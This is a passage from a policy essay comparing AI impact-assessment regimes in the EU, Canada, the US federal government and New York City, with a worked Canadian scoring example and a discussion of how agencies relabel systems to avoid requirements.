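| US, M-25-21 | Federal agencies, for high-impact uses | Before deployment | A yearly list of uses, and summaries of exemptions | Yes |
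| ISO/IEC 42005 | Nobody | The organisation decides | The organisation decides | Voluntary |

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Article 27 was due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed it along with most other duties for high-risk systems. Article 27 covers only sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit and public benefits, and the postponed duties for those uses now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. The European Union says it delayed the duties mainly because the technical standards and the national bodies that will supervise the rules were late.

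If a system is already in use when the duties start, they apply only after a significant change to its design, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A bank that introduces a credit model in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design may therefore never have to assess it. ECNL's *AI Omnibus*, a critique by a European civil-society group, warns that providers are likely to rush non-compliant systems to market before the deadline.

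The amendment also lets organisations reuse parts of the data protection assessment that European privacy law already requires for some systems. In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomes the decision to keep the rights assessment but worries that this shortcut could narrow it to data protection. Copying a section on data security would be harmless, but that section would not cover the income a family loses after being wrongly flagged for fraud.

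### Scoring a benefits tool in Canada

Suppose a Canadian department wants to use a model to choose which benefit claims its staff should review. The maximum scores below are real, but the department's scores are invented.

| Area | Examples of what the questions cover | Questions | Maximum score | Department's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, groups served | 10 | 22 | 12 |
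| System | What it can do, who developed it | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | Whether it can explain its outputs | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | The kind of decision | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Impact | Rights, health, income, reversibility | 20 | 52 | 30 |
| Data | Personal information, accuracy, bias | 16 | 55 | 30 |
| Total | | 65 | 169 | 92 |

The total gives a percentage, which determines the impact level:

92 ÷ 169 ≈ 54%

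This is Level III, "high impact", which runs from 51 to 75 percent. Another 41 questions cover safeguards, such as consultation, privacy and ways to challenge a decision, and are worth up to 77 points. If the department scores at least 80 percent of these, which takes 62 points, it can deduct 15 percent from its risk score:

92 × 0.85 ÷ 169 ≈ 46%

The system is now at Level II, "moderate impact". With 61 points for safeguards, it would have stayed at Level III. The level determines some of the department's duties. Projects at Level II and above need a peer review, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The rules on the type of review and on human involvement in decisions become stricter at higher levels. At every level, departments must test their systems, monitor outcomes and give people a way to challenge decisions.

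The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. If the department could not answer three questions that would have added a total of 8 points, its score would be 84 out of 169, or just under 50 percent. That would put it at Level II even without any deduction for safeguards. Giving unknown answers the highest score would be better, because the department would then have a reason to find out.

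The weights are questionable too. Questions about data can add more points than questions about the impact on people, so a system that does serious harm with simple data can score the same as a fairly harmless one that uses sensitive records. These faults can be fixed. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) describes how the Canadian government has repeatedly revised the criteria and scoring since the assessment became compulsory in 2019.

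### Effects that a completed form could leave out

A department publishes its final assessment before launch, when it can only predict how the system will behave. Before piloting its welfare model, Amsterdam carried out a human rights assessment and corrected the model's bias on old applications, but the bias reversed in the live pilot.

Some harm also comes from rules outside the system. In the Dutch childcare-benefits affair, the all-or-nothing repayment rule did more damage than the risk score. The Canadian form includes questions about economic interests and whether a decision is reversible, so a careful team might have spotted the danger, but a less careful team could have answered that parents had a right to appeal without addressing how they would support themselves in the meantime.

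Other effects would be easy to miss because they involve people the tool never flags. Some might stop claiming benefits for fear of an investigation, and staff might check unflagged claims less carefully. The form also covers one system at a time, so it would not show that several departments were flagging the same people.

An outsider can learn little about any of this from an impact score of 30. The department could instead publish a forecast, such as how many honest claimants the tool will flag, and anyone could compare it with the real number a year later.

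### American agencies at the deadline

OMB gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to meet its requirements for high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports how agencies responded, based on their public inventories and answers to questions.

| Agency | What it did |
|---|---|
| Labor | Said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short |
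| Veterans Affairs | Reported on safeguards for 90 high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to development |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, though its inventory listed the independent review as incomplete |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled a records system as not high-impact |
| Energy | Relabelled two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant as not high-impact |
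| Homeland Security | Published no update until July |

Agencies evidently stopped using some systems, but they could relabel a system instead. Relabelling may often be justified, since a records system or a general office assistant might have little effect on anyone's rights. But the agency that would have to do the extra work also decides whether it is necessary.

The Small Business Administration reported no high-impact uses of AI. By September, its inspector general had concluded that the agency needed better classifications for such uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

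The dispute over classification is mainly about the words "principal basis". In August 2026, the government's personnel office advised agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), the office reasoned that if an official independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the AI's work, the official's review is the justification for the decision. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, replied that a tool can still have a large influence on the outcome.

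Anex-Ries has the better argument. Whether officials review a recommendation independently is a factual question, and the answer varies. Kenyan clinicians fully followed only a fifth of the red-alert advice that experts reviewed, while hurried recruiters might accept nearly every ranking. Testing before deployment could show how independent the review is, but the agency classifies the tool first and has no duty to test it if the label is "not high-impact". Under M-25-21, AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision.

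Agencies can avoid the requirements in two other ways. A chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk or seriously impede critical operations, though waivers have been rare. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt.

FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence-plate tracking tool back to pilot status in July 2026, although its parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), said the tool had been operational since September 2025. DHS also removed the tool's safeguard entries, all of which had read "in-progress". It downgraded a border agency's identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and erased that tool's safeguard entries too. FedScoop had reported in January that DHS appeared to make heavy use of safeguard exemptions. Levinson-Waldman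 and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, conclude that DHS and ICE failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

These episodes support one argument for compulsory assessment, that it leaves a record. Reporters could see what DHS had deleted only because an earlier version was public. But the inventories mostly show whether an agency says it took a step, such as testing or monitoring, and show little about how well it did so.

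### Bias audits that nobody posted

New York City's Local Law 144 places a narrower duty on private employers. Those that use automated tools to make employment decisions must commission an independent bias audit every year, post the results and tell candidates about the tool (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025 and called it "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026).

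State auditors checked 32 companies and found 17 potential violations where the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide. This shows that the city's count was far too low to rely on. The companies may not be typical, so the figures don't show how many employers across the city break the law.

The city struggled most when employers did not disclose that they used AI or post an audit, according to the Comptroller's summary, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. An employer may therefore attract less attention by posting nothing than by posting an unflattering audit. A rejected applicant who doesn't know about the tool has no reason to complain. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that another state audit identified a further weakness, the city's reliance on its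 own agencies to report the AI tools they use. The city replied that its latest annual report had documented a record number of tools.

### What developers don't tell the organisations that use their models

A welfare office that buys a system built on someone else's model cannot answer every question about that system. Article 27 requires organisations to take the supplier's information into account. M-25-21 lets agencies that cannot see the code, model or data test the system from outside, for instance by querying it. Such tests can reveal wrong or biased answers, but not how the developer collected its data or treated the workers who labelled it.

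In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) measured how much developers disclose. They examined 186 reports that developers published at a model's release and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. They scored each for detail on seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the labour behind the data. A score of 0 meant no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 enough detail to understand the result.

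Developers' release reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' evaluations 2.64. Part of this gap arises because the researchers included release reports whether or not they contained an evaluation, but found outside sources by searching for evaluations of the seven topics. The developers' low score is still informative by itself. Only about 15 of the 186 release reports (8 percent) covered data and moderation labour, a topic on which outsiders can find out little without the developer's help.

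The average score for reporting on environmental costs fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released three years later. The earlier figure covers only four models, but scores also fell within individual companies. Developers evidently know how to report these costs and have chosen to stop. One told the researchers that companies often run such evaluations only if they help sell the product or affect business results, or "if regulation forces us".

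That is a good argument for making disclosure compulsory, although we cannot tell from ten interviews how common the attitude is. Local assessment would still be necessary with fuller disclosure. Reuel and colleagues scored how much detail developers gave, not whether their methods were sound, and they deliberately left out effects that depend on where people use a model. Even if a developer scored perfectly on all seven topics, a welfare office would not know whether its staff would over-rely on the system.

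### Has an assessment ever stopped a system?

Supporters of compulsory assessments argue that the requirement makes organisations think about harm while a design is still easy to change. Amsterdam's experience partly supports this. Consulting welfare recipients led the city to drop some variables, but it stopped the project only after a disappointing live pilot.

The American retirements are harder to interpret. In July 2026, DHS listed ICE's "Hurricane Score" as retired. Since 2019, the tool had rated from one to five how likely people with immigration cases were to abscond. The new rules may have led to this, but Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution guessed that the tool had not helped. The Labor Department was more direct. It said it had paused or discontinued AI uses because they failed to meet the federal standards, but did not say how many there were or whether they had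 been harming anyone.

Critics expect self-assessment to turn into paperwork. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), from the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, objects to the European duty's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards. The American experience partly supports the critics, since agencies could satisfy the rule by changing a label. Their criticism is weaker against Canada's system, where departments must publish their results and riskier projects need a peer review, though a reviewer who sees only forecasts cannot tell whether they will come true.

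The EU's staggered dates could help show whether assessments change anything. From December 2027, public authorities will have to assess new high-risk systems, while many older ones can wait until August 2030. Researchers could compare how often authorities correct or withdraw new and older systems, and how many complaints succeed against each. The comparison would be rough because the systems also differ in other ways. A national authority could run a better test by sending a random half of the assessments it receives for outside review and tracking what happens to the people affected by the systems in both halves.
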